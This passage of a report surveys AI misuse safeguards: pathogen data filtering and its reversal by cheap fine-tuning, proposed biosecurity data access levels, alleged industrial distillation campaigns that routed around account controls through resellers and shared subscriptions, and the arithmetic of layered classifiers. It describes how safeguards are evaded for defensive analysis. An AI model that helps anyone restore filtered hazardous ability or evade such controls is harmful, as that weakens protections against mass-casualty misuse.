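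The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from their original training. The models matched the unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences after about $1 of computing at 150 million parameters and $47–79 at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster but had a larger gap to close, so they needed more data relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in language models. A cost of $79 isn't an obstacle, but it could eventually become one if it keeps rising with model size.

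According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that attackers can't get the missing data, but most of the relevant viral sequences are in public databases.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

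Many image cloaks looked strong until someone tried to remove them, and it is easy to overestimate a data filter in the same way. A filtered model's low score on a biology exam doesn't show whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. A useful test gives the tester the model's weights, a realistic dataset, web search and time to try several methods. The protein study tested only fine-tuning, and its researchers acknowledge that editing the weights directly or supplying viral sequences when the model is used might take fewer resources.

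Developers should also expect general tools to make attacks easier, as image editors did for people removing cloaks. Coding agents could handle the technical work of fine-tuning for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. A safeguard that depends on attackers lacking that skill will probably get weaker even if nobody sets out to attack it.

Weapons developers are unlikely to publish their results. Researchers learned a lot about image cloaks because failures did relatively little harm and were easy to see, and anyone could compare an imitation with the original. Nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a filter worked, so AI developers have to rely on substitute tests, and it is uncertain what those tests measure.

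The higher stakes also change what counts as good enough. A cloak that deterred nine in ten mimics would spare an illustrator most of the harm, but few people would be satisfied with a safeguard that stopped nine in ten would-be mass killers, even though it would be well worth having. On the other hand, a single mistake by a chatbot's filter isn't enough for an attack, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and many correct steps.

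### Restricting pathogen data before anyone trains on it

One developer's filter does little if others can still get the same data online. Public health researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Developers also have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so those who filter have to guess.

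*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The levels apply to newly created data, not to data that is already public.

| Level | Data it covers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
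| 2 | Data on traits such as the ability to jump between species, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural ones, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

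In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England's OpenSAFELY system. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop scientists from taking out the weights of any model trained there, because the model could have learned dangerous abilities from the data.

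Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would also cover private companies, whereas many US biosafety rules bind only institutions that take government grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) likewise proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and calls on governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

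The scheme rests on the assumption that a model needs data about dangerous traits to learn to predict them. The protein study partly supports this. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mostly at those families, so they hadn't compensated by learning from related data. But when the largest filtered model trained on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of the performance it had lost on viral mutations. An attacker could therefore regain part of the ability from data that no one proposes to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from sequences alone.

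There are practical objections as well:

- *Cost.* Secure environments are expensive, particularly if they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories.
- *Delay.* Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and some scientists find their decisions arbitrary.
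- *Outbreaks.* *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, asks what the levels would have meant in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only if officials acted quickly, because scientists need to share data before anyone knows how serious an outbreak is.
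- *Other countries.* Data copied abroad is as useful as data copied at home, so the scheme needs every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules.

These problems are serious, but they have to be weighed against the alternative of leaving each developer to filter alone. Restricting new data could also help open science, because developers can release filtered models with less risk if attackers can't get the data they need for fine-tuning. The engineering biology organisation EBRC (2026) makes a related case for controlled access to US government data. Records that are harmless separately might reveal dangerous traits of a pathogen when combined, so access controls would let the government connect more of its databases safely.

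Another option is to restrict access to the models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes vetting users of a biological AI tool according to how risky the tool is. This works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

None of this has a good equivalent for cyberattacks. Licensing knowledge of software flaws would slow a very large number of defenders, and general programming skill would remain available.

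### AI companies try to deny their own data to rivals

Developers that trained their models on other people's work now want to stop competitors from training on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. It can be a cheap way to copy a model's abilities, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

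US companies had tried to prevent this through their terms of use, by blocking customers in certain countries and by cutting off suspicious accounts. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around these measures by using cloud providers, premium subscriptions shared by whole teams, and resellers known as "transfer stations". When one route closed, their software switched to another. Websites have a similar problem with scrapers that hide behind home internet connections.

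The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful as training data. The altered answers would be a kind of Nightshade for text. They would also face an opponent similar to Nightshade's, since the agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Unlike an artist, a model's operator can see who is asking and change the method at any time. But the operator can't recall answers that a rival has saved. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably worse than an open refusal.

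The evidence for the accusations is mixed. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for earlier claims about Kimi K3. The September advisory is more detailed and lists the models that each company allegedly targeted, but parts of the list are puzzling. For example, according to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5 by mid-2025 to train models including R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so account controls could not have prevented its use.

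*U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. The published figures don't show how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI overall, so the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is harder to support than the claim that it happened.

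China's government rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms (Xinhua (2026), *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is mainly about unauthorised access and scale. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry didn't address the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was known to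 have rebutted them.

For weapons and cyberattack risks, the classifiers that operators already run may be the most useful protection, because a rival can't train on an answer that a classifier blocked. Controlling one model's outputs in this way also denies inputs to rival models trained on its answers.

### What developers combine, and how much it helps

In August 2026, Isabella Duan and colleagues reviewed how leading developers guard against extreme misuse, in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. They group current practice into five safeguards at three levels:

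- In the model itself, developers filter pretraining data and use post-training techniques such as refusal training.
- In deployment, they monitor use and control who has access.
- In governance, they evaluate models before deployment, which helps them decide on the conditions of release and the safeguards needed.

Only the filtering is input denial, and most of the other measures depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Bengio and colleagues found that companies differ widely in how much they disclose, which makes it hard to compare how well they carry out these measures.

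Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose classifiers stop 95% of harmful attempts, and a filtered model can usefully answer 20% of those that get through. Then

share of attempts that succeed = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

If an attacker downloads the weights and runs the model without classifiers, only the filter remains, and 20% of attempts succeed. The table also includes an unfiltered model, on the assumption that it would give a useful answer to every request that reached it.

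| | Hosted, with classifiers | Downloaded, without classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 5% | 100% |
| Filtered model | 1% | 20% |

Filtering cuts the success rate to a fifth in both columns, which prevents 80 successes per 100 attempts on the downloaded model but only 4 on the hosted one. This helps explain why a company that keeps its weights private might not think filtering is worth the loss to science. The 20% success rate on the downloaded model could also rise, since anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it.

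The 1% figure would be too low if the people who get past the classifiers are those whom the filter hinders least. Suppose 90 of every 100 attempts come from novices and 10 from experts. The classifiers stop all the novices and half the experts, which is still 95% overall. Without the classifiers, the filtered model could usefully answer 12 of the novices' requests and 8 of the experts', which is still 20% overall. It can help more of the experts because they can supply missing facts themselves. Of the five expert requests that get past the classifiers, the model would then answer about four, so the success rate is 4%, four times the simple estimate.

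Shared mistakes could have the same effect. If a developer uses one list of dangerous subjects to build both the filter and the classifiers, a subject missing from the list gets past both. But the layers can also reinforce each other, because an attacker who pastes a hazardous paper into the prompt to replace the filtered knowledge gives the classifiers more to recognise.

A success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the operator notices and closes the account. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, therefore have testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and use that estimate to calculate the remaining risk. This calculation still covers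 only one company's model, and Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model could look for another that will help them.
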